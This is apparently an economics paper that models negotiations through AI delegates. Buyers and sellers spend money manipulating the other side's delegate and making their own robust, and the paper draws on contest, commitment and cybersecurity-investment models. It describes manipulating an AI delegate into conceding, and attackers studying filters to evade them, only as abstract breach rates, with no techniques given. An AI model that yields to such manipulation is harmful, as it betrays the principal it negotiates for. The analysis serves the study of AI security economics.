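*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker of this kind, who makes independent attempts at a fixed cost *c* each and gains *G* if at least one succeeds. He does not attack if the breach rate is at or below 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*). When *c* is small relative to *G*, this is almost exactly *c*/*G*, the threshold derived above.

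The main difference is that their attacker decides in advance how many attempts to buy, which would suit a buyer who can't see until the end whether each attempt has worked. He therefore buys too few to be certain of success. Under their formula, a buyer facing the $9,000 demand under capture pays for about 640 attempts. The delegate resists them all about 28% of the time, and the seller averages about $2,500, the same as it would get from the largest demand the buyer wouldn't attack. So the high demand doesn't reduce this seller's average payoff, but it adds risk, and the buyer still wastes about $3,200 on attempts.

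Ebel and Mitra also found that when a delegate's defences improve, the counterpart at first attacks it more. In the $9,000 example, the buyer pays for 88 attempts against a delegate with a breach rate of 5%, because that many will nearly always produce a breach. He pays for 640 at 0.2% and a maximum of about 660 at 0.15%, and he gives up once the rate falls below about 0.056%. An increase in attacks after a seller strengthens its delegate therefore doesn't show that the money was wasted.

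The defender in their model moves first. Its best policy may be to spend enough to deter every attack (a sum they call the "Price of Deterrence"), to spend less, or to spend nothing. A slight change in the system's initial vulnerability can change which of these is best. They also found that the defender should generally spend substantially more than the one-sided Gordon–Loeb model recommends.

The machine example has similar jumps. Under capture, halving the breach rate from 0.2% to 0.1% raises the largest unattacked demand from $2,500 to $5,000. This improvement is worth nothing to the seller, who could get $5,000 without a delegate. Halving the breach rate again, to 0.05%, raises the demand to $10,000, so the seller should be willing to pay up to $5,000 for the two improvements together.

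In all of these calculations, the seller sets the breach rate and the buyer takes it as given. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the attacker's spending on AI makes attacks more powerful and also wears down the defender's protection, as when an attacker studies a filter to evade it. The second effect grows with the defender's spending, because there is more protection to wear down. More defence can therefore increase the attacker's return from spending more.

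Invented numbers in Bono's formula show how this works. Suppose an investment makes attacks 20% more powerful and halves the effectiveness of any protection. It raises the breach probability from 50% to 55% against a system with no added protection, from 33% to 44% against a moderately protected system, and from 3% to 7% against a very heavily protected one. The attacker gains more than twice as much against the moderately protected system as against either of the others. More protection still makes the defender safer in every case, but a defender with moderate protection has to expect a more determined attacker.

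In Bono's model, this arms race has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, if the attacker cannot wear down protection too quickly. He also shows that a defender with many points of entry does much better when signs of attack at one point help it detect attacks at the others. A delegate that receives messages, attached documents and web pages has several such points. Bono argues that firms will spend too much on their own defences and share too little information about attacks, but says he has not formally derived this.

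Some defences work after an attack has succeeded. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who can invest in finding weaknesses before the attacker does and in repairing damage faster. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds; here the defender commits, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher when a successful attack is worth more or the attacker is better at searching, and lower when searching costs more.

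The numbers used to illustrate the model are not calibrated to real attacks. When the two rates are both 1 and the threshold is 4, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates deters the attacker. But if both kinds of defence are expensive enough, the defender does better to spend less and accept some successful attacks. In one case, paying for faster repair cut the expected duration of compromise from 0.58 to 0.25 time units, while the probability of compromise stayed at 58%.

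Repair matters in their model because the attacker profits only while the compromise lasts. A buyer who manipulates a delegate into signing at $40,000 gets the whole gain at once, so finding the weakness a day later helps the seller only if the sale can be undone. If a court or platform cancelled half of all manipulated deals and restored the original offer, each success would be worth half as much to the buyer, so he would have to spend twice as much on average to get a manipulated deal that stood.

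The three models that include an attacker all fix his gain, either per successful attack (Ebel and Mitra; Bono) or per unit of time that the compromise lasts (Majumdar and Chavan). But in a negotiation, the seller can change what the buyer gains from an attack by changing the demand. If the delegate with a breach rate of 0.2% and a $5 attempt cost fails by release, a buyer facing a demand of $9,000 attacks until the delegate gives way, and the seller ends up with $5,000. At a demand of $7,500, the buyer accepts immediately, so the seller gets $2,500 more without spending anything on security.

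## Two delegates with fixed chances of holding: published models and tests with people

So far the buyer has negotiated for himself. If he sends a delegate too, the seller can no longer count on him to concede. Suppose each side tells its delegate to accept nothing less than the whole $10,000, and each delegate holds with the same fixed probability, *q*, independently of the other. If both hold, the talks break down and neither side gets anything. If only one holds, its principal takes everything. If both fail, they fail by release, and the principals split the gains evenly. Each side's expected share is

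*q*(1 − *q*) × 1 + (1 − *q*)² × ½ = (1 − *q*²)/2

The table compares this with what happens when only one side sends a delegate.

| Hold rate | Chance of breakdown, two delegates | Each side's average, two delegates | One delegate: its principal's average | One delegate: the other side's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | $4,550 | $6,500 | $3,500 |
| 60% | 36% | $3,200 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
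| 90% | 81% | $950 | $9,500 | $500 |

With no delegates, each side would get $5,000, so two delegates leave both sides worse off. Yet each side gains by sending one, because a delegate with hold rate *q* multiplies its principal's average by 1 + *q* whether or not the other side sends one too. At a hold rate of 60%, a delegate raises the seller's average from $5,000 to $8,000 if the buyer has none, and from $2,000 to $3,200 if he has one.

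Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found this result in a model where bargainers can try to commit at a small cost. They discarded, step by step, every choice that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. When each attempt succeeds with a probability *q* below 1, only one outcome remains, and it ends in conflict with probability *q*². *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes the model as one in which both sides demand the entire surplus and chance alone determines whether each sticks or backs down.

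The even split after two failures is a simplification. Tatur notes that when both bargainers compromise, the model divides the money in a proportion fixed in advance, which need not be even. If the seller would get 60% in that case, at a hold rate of 30% it would average $5,040 and the buyer $4,060. The total is still $9,100, because only breakdowns destroy value, and the seller still gets less than the $6,000 it would get if nobody sent a delegate. The cost of each delegate must also be subtracted from these figures.

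### Why perfect delegates are different

A delegate is worth less against a reliable opponent. When the buyer already has a delegate, sending one brings the seller an extra $1,200 on average if both hold 60% of the time, $450 if both hold 90% of the time, and about $50 if both hold 99% of the time. If both always hold (*q* = 1), the seller gets nothing whether or not it sends a delegate, so it would rather save the cost.

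Ellingsen and Miettinen found three outcomes when commitments never fail. In two, one side commits and takes everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. Suppose a perfect delegate in the machine example costs $100. If each side sends one 98% of the time, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. The talks then break down about 96% of the time, and each side nets $100 on average.

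If the delegates have different probabilities of holding, *q*ₛ for the seller's and *q*ᵦ for the buyer's, the seller's expected share is (1 − *q*ᵦ)(1 + *q*ₛ)/2. With hold rates of 60% and 30%, the seller averages $5,600 and the buyer $2,600, so the seller gains from the contest even though 18% of the talks break down. But if the buyer's delegate holds more than half the time, even a delegate that always holds cannot bring the seller's average back up to $5,000.

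These results assume that delegates fail by release. If they fail by capture instead, and the two sides still get half each on average when both delegates fail, sending a delegate is less tempting. At a hold rate of 60%, a buyer who faces the seller's delegate averages $4,000 if he negotiates in person and $3,200 if he sends his own delegate, so he doesn't send one. At 30%, neither side wants to be the first to send a delegate, because a lone delegate would earn its principal only $3,000. The trap in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model therefore arises when delegates fail harmlessly.

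### When bargainers choose whether to back down

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave the first formal model of this problem. In the model, both sides announce demands without knowing how costly it will be to back down. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns its own cost, but not the other's, and then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other side's. Crawford showed that the talks can fail even though both bargainers are rational. If a high cost of backing down is unlikely enough, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone) carries some risk of failure.

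Dutta reworks the model so that backing down costs more than the whole prize with probability *q* and nothing otherwise. For any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which both sides demand a share of (1 + *q*)/2 and the talks fail with probability *q*². When *q* is 30%, each side demands $6,500 and averages $4,550, the same average as when both demand everything. Smaller demands reduce what the winner takes from the loser, but breakdown remains just as likely as long as the demands are incompatible.

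When each delegate has a 90% chance of holding, each side demands $9,500 and the talks fail 81% of the time. Neither side gains by lowering its demand to fit the other's, because the other's demand leaves it only $500, while keeping its own demand at $9,500 is worth $950 on average.

If *q* is below one half, Dutta shows that no equilibrium avoids the risk. Two delegates that both insist on exactly half illustrate why. If the seller tells its delegate to insist on everything instead, and the hold rate is 30%, the seller gets $10,000 with probability 21%, nothing with probability 9%, and $5,000 otherwise. The average is $5,600, more than the $5,000 it would get by insisting on half. At a hold rate of 60%, the same change brings the average down to $4,400. The break-even hold rate is 50%.

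An agreement to demand half therefore looks stable when both delegates are fairly reliable. Ellingsen and Miettinen's method rules it out because a delegate that insists on half costs something to send and never earns its principal more than having no delegate. A strictly rational seller would therefore not send one, and the buyer could then demand everything. So the prediction that two delegates that each hold 90% of the time will usually prevent a deal depends on principals giving up a fair and workable mandate to save a small cost. The laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that people do this.

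### When a larger demand stiffens the other side

Dutta objects mainly to the fixed success probability. If retreat can have any cost, from nothing to more than the whole prize, a larger demand strengthens the other side's commitment by making it harder to give in. Suppose retreating would cost the buyer $2,000. If the seller demands $7,000, the buyer can concede, take the remaining $3,000 and be $1,000 ahead. If the seller demands $9,000, the buyer would lose $1,000 by conceding, so he sticks to his own demand.

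Dutta assumes that after both sides announce their demands, they learn almost exactly how much each would lose by retreating. One of the paper's examples is the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which way public opinion would swing. Rallies and polls then showed that Hazare would lose far more by retreating than the government would, and the government backed down.

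If both sides face the same uncertain cost, conflict disappears from the model. The side with the clearly larger demand always gives way, so each side wants to ask for a little less than the other, and incompatible demands cannot last. If the costs are independent, conflict disappears when high costs are likely enough, meaning that the chance of a cost below any given share of the prize is no greater than that share. In the machine example, this means at most a 20% chance of a cost below $2,000 and at most a 50% chance of one below $5,000. An even split is then an equilibrium. Stronger commitments therefore help to prevent conflict in this model, whereas they cause more of it in Ellingsen and Miettinen's.

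Conflict can still occur when high costs are rare, but its probability may be negligible. In Dutta's numerical example, costs average about 12% of the prize and each side demands 59.85% of it. The talks fail only if both sides' costs exceed 40.15% of the prize, which has a probability of about one in 100,000.

However, this result depends on each side being slightly unsure of the exact cost, because that uncertainty determines which side gives way. In an example Dutta constructs, both sides know their common cost precisely. Both can then demand three quarters of the prize in equilibrium, and the talks fail 10% of the time. The later Dutta paper on competing attempts at commitment also links demands to commitment strength. It finds immediate agreement between bargainers who are familiar with each other, but also equilibria with delay.

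An AI delegate doesn't weigh the cost of backing down the way a politician does, and if its failures don't depend on the demands, the fixed-probability model fits it better. But a delegate might well hold more firmly when it is offered nothing than when it is offered a moderate share. In an invented example, the buyer's delegate demands everything. It holds 60% of the time against a seller who also demands everything, but only 30% of the time against one who demands $6,000. The seller's delegate holds 60% of the time in both cases. The seller averages $3,200 with the larger demand and $3,920 with the smaller one, and the chance of breakdown falls from 36% to 18%.

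### Two delegates that hardly ever hold

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, delegates with only a tiny chance of holding make little difference. If the seller's delegate holds 3% of the time and the buyer's 1%, the seller averages about $5,100 and the buyer about $4,900.

In Tatur's model, the seller would get about $7,500. The two sides first propose prices and try to commit to them. If neither then insists on its price, they settle on a price between the two. This resembles wage bargaining in Germany. In Tatur's example, the union IG Metall demanded a 5.5% rise in Baden-Württemberg in 2015, employers offered 2.2%, and the two sides settled on 3.4%.

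The compromise depends on the proposals, so a small advantage in commitment changes what both sides propose at the start. If the seller's delegate holds 3% of the time and the buyer's holds 1%, in Tatur's equations the seller demands $7,575 and the buyer offers $7,425. They nearly always settle close to $7,500. Both delegates hold, and the talks fail, only three times in 10,000.

As both hold rates shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio, the two proposals converge on a single division. If both sides care only about money and always meet exactly in the middle, the seller's share is

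*q*ₛ / (*q*ₛ + *q*ᵦ)

A delegate that is three times as likely to hold as its opponent therefore gets three quarters of the gains, whether the hold rates are 3% and 1% or 0.03% and 0.01%. Tatur also finds that the outcome depends on how often a party loses something by breaking a commitment, and that making this loss larger often brings no further benefit.

Surprisingly, the better haggler can end up with the smaller share in this model. If the hold rates are equal but the buyer haggles better, so that every compromise lands 60% of the way towards his proposal, the seller gets 60% of the gains. Because compromise is so attractive to the buyer, he is less inclined to insist on his own price, and the seller can safely ask for more.

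Tatur contrasts these results with those of Kambe (1999), in which a bargainer chooses a demand and then, with a small probability, becomes stubborn and insists on it. As both bargainers' probabilities approach zero in Kambe's model, their ratio stops affecting the result, so a seller who is three times as likely as the buyer to become stubborn gets the same share as one who is equally likely. This is because Kambe's bargainers can imitate a stubborn one for a long time, and the result depends on the ratio of the logarithms of the two probabilities. That ratio is about 1.3 for 3% and 1%, about 1.1 for 0.03% and 0.01%, and approaches 1 as the probabilities shrink further. Kambe's bargainers also make compatible demands and settle at once, whereas Tatur's make slightly incompatible demands and then compromise.

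Which model suits a pair of weak AI delegates depends on how the talks run. A threefold advantage in reliability could be worth a lot if the talks end after one exchange of proposals and a short attempt at compromise, but it may be worth little if each side can hold out for weeks. We can learn little from either result about delegates that hold 60% or 90% of the time. Tatur proves the theorem only for hold rates below some small threshold, and observes that many different divisions are possible when both rates are close to 1.

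### Mandates that wear off or get replaced

In the models so far, a breakdown is permanent, but real negotiators often resume talks. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, model talks with no fixed end, in which each commitment lasts until it decays at random and the bargainer can then make a new one. The two sides start with incompatible offers and wait until one side's commitment decays, then agree. Faster decay leads to more equal terms. On average, a bargainer gets more if it is more patient, more firmly committed or less averse to risk.

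Here conflict delays the deal instead of ending it. Suppose each delegate in the machine example has a 90% chance of holding each day, and every day of deadlock costs the two sides $200 between them. The two sides lose about $850 on average before a delegate gives way. If each delegate's chance of holding is 60%, they lose about $110. When one failed round ends the talks for good, the average loss is $8,100 at 90% and $3,600 at 60%.

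How long a commitment lasts matters as much as its strength. Miettinen and Perea point out that the 2008 conflict result requires commitments that bargainers can attempt only before the talks and cannot reverse. In their own model, commitments are certain to hold but expire after each round, as when delegates leave the table to collect new instructions, and the two sides reach agreement immediately. With many rounds and negligible commitment costs, the side that responds to the first offer gets slightly more than the other, about 53% of the value if each round of delay destroys 10% of it. A seller who can rewrite an AI delegate's mandate in seconds may be closer to this model than to the one with irreversible commitments, provided the buyer knows the seller can do so.

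Inefficient outcomes can return when more than two parties bargain. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members each declare that they will reject any share below a threshold they choose. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability. If everyone has to agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient. A plausible reason is that a majority can leave out a member who demands too much.

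### What people do when they can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitments with 288 students in Jena. In each of 16 rounds, a student bargained over €12 with a new partner. One, the proposer, suggested a division, and the other, the responder, set a minimum. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing, so €10 was at stake.

The experiment had three versions, with 96 students in each. In the first, the responder's minimum stayed secret until the proposer had made an offer. In the second, the proposer saw the minimum beforehand, and the responder could not go below it. In the third, both players made binding commitments at the same time. A responder who cared only about money would commit to €10 in the second version. The prediction for the third is the same, because the proposer has no reason to commit, as in Miettinen and Perea's one-round model.

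No responder in the data committed to €10. The average commitment was about €6.45, and it was only around 34 cents higher in the second version than in the third. Proposers in the third version did commit, usually to half. By the last rounds of that version, nearly all commitments were for €5 or €6, and the two sides almost never deadlocked.

The ability to commit made bargaining more efficient. By the end, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely in the second version than in the first, and about 26 points more likely in the third. Responders earned roughly €2.30 to €2.40 more than without commitments. Proposers' earnings did not differ significantly from those in the first version, so the responders' gain came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed.

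A simple preference for equal shares does not explain the results. Proposers in the first version had much the same strategic advantage as responders in the second, but they asked for considerably more, and their demands grew with experience. Chlaß and Miettinen think two other motives fit better. People may repay restraint with restraint, or they may care whether both sides have a fair range of choices. If so, a responder who could have demanded almost everything but asks for half gives the proposer a reason to cooperate.

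The prediction of conflict between reliable delegates assumes that principals give up a mandate for half because it brings them nothing extra. Proposers in the experiment had even less reason to commit, since doing so could only hurt them, but they committed to half anyway. This makes it more plausible that two firms with 90% delegates would also settle on even mandates. It is weaker evidence that firms would do so with delegates that hold 30% of the time, because all the commitments in the experiment were certain to hold. A player facing a demand for half could therefore gain nothing by demanding more, whereas he could gain against a delegate that usually fails.

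Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose both a minimum and a penalty for accepting less. If the penalty is smaller than the minimum, the commitment is only partial. For example, a seller with a $9,000 minimum and a $2,000 penalty would still gain $1,000 by accepting $3,000 and paying the penalty. Many responders chose partial commitments, even though proposers conceded more to fully credible ones. Some proposers could commit as well, but knowing about the proposer's commitment did not change what responders chose. The risk of deadlock, which is central to the theory, did not seem to influence them. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, by contrast, responders asked for slightly less when proposers could commit too.

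The closest experiment to the case of the seller's machine is by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), who let players bargain through human delegates whose incentives the other side could see. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, sending a delegate helped the side that sent it, whether that side made the offer or responded to one. This supports Schelling's basic claim about delegation. But the design ruled out the deadlock that can follow when both sides commit at the same moment, so the experiment cannot show whether two delegates would leave both sides worse off.

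No player in any of these experiments could attack the other side's commitment. In the Jena experiment the computer enforced it, and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues only the responder could undo it, by paying the penalty. The participants may have settled for half partly because they had no way to get more, but a buyer who can manipulate a delegate has one. If a delegate that fails by capture is easy to break, a fair demand protects the seller only if the buyer has scruples about manipulation, which these experiments did not test.

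## When both sides attack each other's delegates

If the seller and the buyer each send a delegate that demands the whole $10,000, and failure means release, the seller's expected share is (1 − *q*ᵦ)(1 + *q*ₛ)/2. Both hold rates have been fixed so far, but in this section each side can spend money to protect its own delegate and attack the other's. Unless a source is cited, the calculations below are illustrative, not published results.

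### Attack is worth more than defence at the margin

Suppose both delegates hold 60% of the time. One extra percentage point on the seller's own hold rate is worth $20 to the seller on average, while one point off the buyer's hold rate is worth $80. At hold rates of 30% the figures are $35 and $65, and at 90% they are $5 and $95. As a fraction of the gains from trade, a small change is worth

(1 − *q*ᵦ)/2 per unit added to *q*ₛ, and (1 + *q*ₛ)/2 per unit taken off *q*ᵦ

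A firmer delegate helps the seller only when the buyer's delegate gives way, raising the seller's receipts from $5,000 to $10,000. If the buyer's delegate holds, the seller gets nothing either way. Making the buyer's delegate give way always helps the seller, raising its receipts from nothing to $10,000 if its own delegate holds and to $5,000 if it doesn't. Attacking the buyer's delegate is therefore worth at least as much to the seller as strengthening its own, and the two are worth the same only when both delegates always give way.

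Spending on attack also makes spending on defense more valuable, and vice versa, so a side that is good at one has more reason to invest in the other. If the seller's attacks lower the buyer's hold rate from 60% to 30%, the value of adding a percentage point to the seller's own hold rate rises from $20 to $35. If the seller raises its own hold rate from 60% to 90%, the value of taking a point off the buyer's rises from $80 to $95.

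Economists who study contests make a similar distinction between effort, which improves a player's own chance of winning, and sabotage, which damages a rival's. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, point out that sabotage indirectly helps the saboteur because the players' chances of winning always add up to one. Two delegates' hold rates have no fixed sum, since both can hold or both can fail, so lowering one delegate's hold rate by a point is not worth the same as raising the other's by a point.

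### From spending to hold rates

To work out how much each side will spend, we need a rule that turns spending into hold rates. Economists call such a rule a contest function. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to a production function whose inputs work against each other. The most common version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study firms and lobbyists competing for government favours. In its simplest form, a player's chance of winning equals that player's share of the total spending. For the seller's delegate this gives

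*q*ₛ = *r*ₛ / (*r*ₛ + *a*ᵦ)

where *r*ₛ is what the seller spends on robustness and *a*ᵦ is what the buyer spends on attack. If the seller spends $300 and the buyer $100, the delegate holds 75% of the time. If both double their spending, nothing changes.

This formula would follow from a race to find a weakness. Suppose the delegate has one serious weakness, which the seller's testers are trying to find and repair and the buyer is trying to find and exploit. If each side's chance of finding it in the next hour is proportional to its spending, the seller finds it first with probability *r*ₛ/(*r*ₛ + *a*ᵦ).

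The formula has other justifications. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the family it belongs to from a short list of general properties, and *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the formula as particularly well suited to cybersecurity investment problems. The empirical evidence is thinner; Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict* (2007), knew of no estimates of contest functions for conflict. For AI delegates the formula is a convenient assumption, and the exact dollar figures below depend on it.

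### What each side spends

The seller chooses *r*ₛ and *a*ₛ to maximise its expected share minus its spending:

(1 − *q*ᵦ)(1 + *q*ₛ)/2 − *r*ₛ − *a*ₛ

Each side should keep spending on robustness, and on attack, until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. Because the two sides are alike, look for a solution in which both choose the same *r* and *a*, and write *S* for *r* + *a*. An extra unit of robustness then raises a delegate's own hold rate by *a*/*S*², which equals (1 − *q*)/*S*. An extra unit of attack lowers the other delegate's by *r*/*S*², which equals *q*/*S*. Multiplying each by its marginal value gives two conditions:

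- for robustness, (1 − *q*)²/(2*S*) = 1
- for attack, *q*(1 + *q*)/(2*S*) = 1

Both can be true only if (1 − *q*)² = *q*(1 + *q*). The *q*² terms cancel, leaving 1 − 2*q* = *q*, so *q* = 1/3. Then *S* = (2/3)²/2 = 2/9. A third of this, 2/27, goes to robustness, and two thirds, 4/27, goes to attack.

In the machine example, each side spends about $741 on protecting its delegate and $1,481 on attacking the other one. The talks break down one time in nine. Each side averages $4,444 before costs and $2,222 after them, or 2/9 of the gains. A peaceful even split would give each side $5,000. Of the $2,778 each side loses, $556 comes from breakdowns and $2,222 from spending that mostly cancels out.

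Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the buyer stops protecting his delegate but keeps attacking the seller's, he can get at most about $1,890. If he stops attacking, the seller's delegate always keeps its commitment and the buyer gets nothing.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas solve a simpler contest, in which each side has only one kind of spending and the winner takes everything. With a $10,000 prize and the same basic formula, each side spends $2,500 and nets $2,500 on average. Both sides therefore do slightly worse when they negotiate through delegates that can be attacked than when they fight outright over the money.

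Peace cannot last in a single deal under this formula. If nobody spends anything, a buyer who puts a few dollars into attack and a few into robustness breaks the seller's delegate and makes his own unbreakable. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a serious flaw, because in reality sides sometimes live in peace or submit without a fight. He proposed a function in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio. A side that spends nothing then keeps some chance of winning, and an opponent who spends a little gains only a small advantage. In his example, two players share a prize of 100 equally and neither gains by spending anything.

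Hirshleifer's version may suit delegates better in one respect, because a current model resists some attacks even when its user has spent nothing on protecting it. Suppose both delegates hold half the time before anyone spends anything, and each further dollar achieves no more than the one before. To each side, the first percentage point off the other delegate's hold rate is worth $75, while the first point added to its own delegate's rate is worth only $25. If the first point off the other's rate costs more than $75, neither side attacks. Even without attacks, both delegates still demand everything instead of splitting fairly, so a quarter of the talks break down and each side averages $3,750.

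### Why easier attack can leave both sides better off

So far a dollar of attack has offset a dollar of robustness. If it offsets *k* dollars instead, the formula becomes *q*ₛ = *r*ₛ/(*r*ₛ + *k a*ᵦ), and the same steps lead to (1 − *q*)² = *kq*(1 + *q*). The table shows the results when attack is four times as effective or a quarter as effective.

| What $1 of attack counts for | Hold rate | Chance of breakdown | Attack spending, each side | Robustness spending, each side | Net receipts, each side |
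|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 54% | 29% | $1,914 | $568 | $1,046 |
| $1 | 33% | 11% | $1,481 | $741 | $2,222 |
| $4 | 15% | 2% | $755 | $553 | $3,573 |

Each side keeps about 36% of the gains when attack is easy and about 10% when it is hard, which is surprising because each side is more exposed when attack is easy. The reason is that a delegate that demands everything does harm mainly when it meets another one like it. Easy attacks undo both delegates' commitments, and the principals then bargain as they would have without delegates. In this model each side's net share is (1 − *q*)²/2, so anything that makes both delegates firmer leaves both principals with less. As attack becomes more effective, each side's net share approaches one half.

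When attack becomes four times as effective, each side gains $1,351. About $436 of that comes from fewer breakdowns and $915 from lower spending. The sides spend less because breaking a weak delegate takes little money. Breaking the other side's delegate is also worth less, because a side whose own delegate rarely holds will usually still get only half of the gains.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas use "effectiveness" in a different sense. Their parameter measures how strongly the result of a contest depends on relative spending, whichever side does the spending, while *k* measures how attack compares with defence. Their finding that greater effectiveness makes both sides spend more and end up with less therefore doesn't contradict the one above, and it applies to delegates too. If hold rates depend on the square roots of the two sides' spending, so that outspending the other side matters less, each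 side's net receipts rise from $2,222 to about $3,020.

Measures that make attacks more expensive can therefore backfire when both sides send greedy delegates. Chowdhury and Gürtler count the effort of hiding sabotage and the punishment for detected sabotage among its costs. If such costs quadruple the price of an attack and nobody benefits from them, each side's net receipts fall to $1,046, as the first row of the table shows. Fines paid to the victim work better. If they make up three quarters of the higher price, each side gets back $1,436 on average and nets about $2,480, slightly more than without fines.

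### Does the result survive weaker assumptions?

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that both delegates demand everything and that the principals split the gains evenly if both delegates fail. Lowering both demands to $9,000 changes little. Each side then nets about $3,890 when attack is easy, $2,820 when it matches defence and $1,800 when it is hard, so the order is the same and the gaps are a little narrower.

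Fair mandates reverse the order. Suppose each side tells its delegate to accept an even split, and each can see what the other has spent on robustness before deciding whether to attack. A buyer who breaks ranks will demand everything and attack the seller's delegate. He gets $10,000 if it gives way but nothing if it holds, because the two mandates are then incompatible, and he gives up a safe $5,000 to try. The seller can make this unprofitable by spending enough on robustness:

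| What $1 of attack counts for | Robustness needed to deter an attack | Net receipts with fair mandates | Net receipts in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $214 | $4,786 | $1,046 |
| $1 | $858 | $4,142 | $2,222 |
| $4 | $3,431 | $1,569 | $3,573 |

With fair mandates, both sides want attack to be hard, because then a little protection is enough to keep the peace. Even if they can choose whichever arrangement is better for them, they do best when attack is hard and worst when it is easy. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) studies this kind of peace in a model where owners can fortify their property and others can try to seize it. It focuses on the possibility that nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and every claim is fully secure.

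The seller's spending deters the buyer only if he can see it. If it were hidden, a seller who expected no attack could save the $858 without provoking one. The buyer would expect this and attack. Deterrence also costs more if delegates fail by capture, because the buyer can then give his own delegate a fair mandate, fall back on the even split whenever his attacks fail, and collect the rest whenever one succeeds. Deterring him would cost the seller $1,250 when attack is hard, and the full $5,000 when attack and defence are equally effective.

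The results also depend on the even split after a double failure. Two captured delegates might each sign the other side's terms, leaving two contradictory contracts and a dispute. If the dispute uses up half the gains, each side nets about $1,420 when attack is easy, $820 when it matches defence and $370 when it is hard. Easier attack still helps, but by much less. If a double failure destroys the deal, each side spends as much as it expects to win and nets nothing, however effective attack is.

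An uneven split matters less than one might expect. Suppose the seller gets 60% when both delegates fail. If attack and defence are equally effective, the seller nets about $2,280 and the buyer about $2,180. The gap is small because the buyer has more to lose if his delegate fails, so he protects it better. If attack is four times as effective, both net more, about $4,190 for the seller and $2,950 for the buyer.

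The principals might also settle before the delegates meet. Real adversaries often do this, but Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, points out that costly preparations such as arming or litigation change what each side would get if talks failed, and so affect the bargain. Suppose both sides have already spent their money, know the two hold rates, and divide equally whatever they save by not letting the delegates fight it out. The seller's share is then

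½ + (*q*ₛ − *q*ᵦ)/2

For example, if the seller's delegate holds 60% of the time and the buyer's holds 30%, the seller gets $6,500. Raising a side's own hold rate by one percentage point is now worth $50 to it, the same as lowering the other side's by one point, so attack loses its advantage. Each side nets $2,500 when attack and defence are equally effective, and $3,400 when attack is either four times or a quarter as effective as defence. A settlement avoids every breakdown, but both sides still spend money on attack and defence to improve their position in the negotiation. When attack and defence are equally effective, they spend more than they would have in the contest.

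Delegates that are easy to manipulate therefore benefit both sides only when both insist on far more than half, they can't settle beforehand, and there is still something to share if both delegates fail to resist. An example would be two firms that have set their delegates to demand everything and cannot call them back. Firms that can agree on fair mandates, and can show each other how well they protect those mandates, have good reason to want delegates that are hard to manipulate.

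### When one side is the better attacker

When only one side's attacks improve, the other side does not benefit. If the buyer's attacks become four times as effective and the seller's do not change, the seller's delegate holds only about 9% of the time and the buyer's about 46%. The buyer then nets about $4,960 and the seller about $1,390. If the seller catches up, both net $3,573. Each side therefore wants to improve its own attacks whatever the other does, and in this model the resulting arms race leaves both better off than if neither had improved.

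A side with a larger budget doesn't necessarily attack better. Each side in the equal contest spends $2,222, and a firm with a million dollars to spare has no reason to spend more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a related effect, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. When two equally productive sides divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them, the poorer side puts a larger fraction into fighting. If their resources aren't too unequal, both arm to the same level and get the same payoff.

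A side with much less at stake may stop competing if the result depends on the difference in spending. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, one player values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and wins 93% of the time. The second spends nothing and wins the other 7%. Similarly, a small supplier facing a determined corporate buyer might add nothing to the protection its delegate already has from the model's developer.

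### When the two sides deal with each other again

Two firms that expect to keep trading could agree not to attack each other's delegates. Suppose they sell each other similar machines, one deal after another. While the truce lasts, neither spends anything and each gets $5,000 per deal. If one attacks, the other notices, and both go back to the contest for good, each netting $2,222 per deal.

Under the ratio formula, a cheater facing an unprotected delegate can take almost the whole $10,000 for a few dollars. Cheating therefore gains $5,000 now and loses $2,778 on every later deal. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a dollar from the next deal compared with a dollar today, allowing for both the delay and the chance that there will be no next deal. Restraint is worthwhile if

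½/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + (2/9)δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 9/14

or about 64%. If the delay between deals is too short to matter, each firm must think there is at least a 64% chance of another deal. Regular trading partners will usually meet this condition, while someone selling one used machine to a stranger will not.

The firms can deter cheating by threatening a temporary conflict instead of a permanent one. If δ is 90% and cheating is always noticed, three deals of conflict followed by a return to the truce are enough to make cheating unprofitable, but two are not quite enough.

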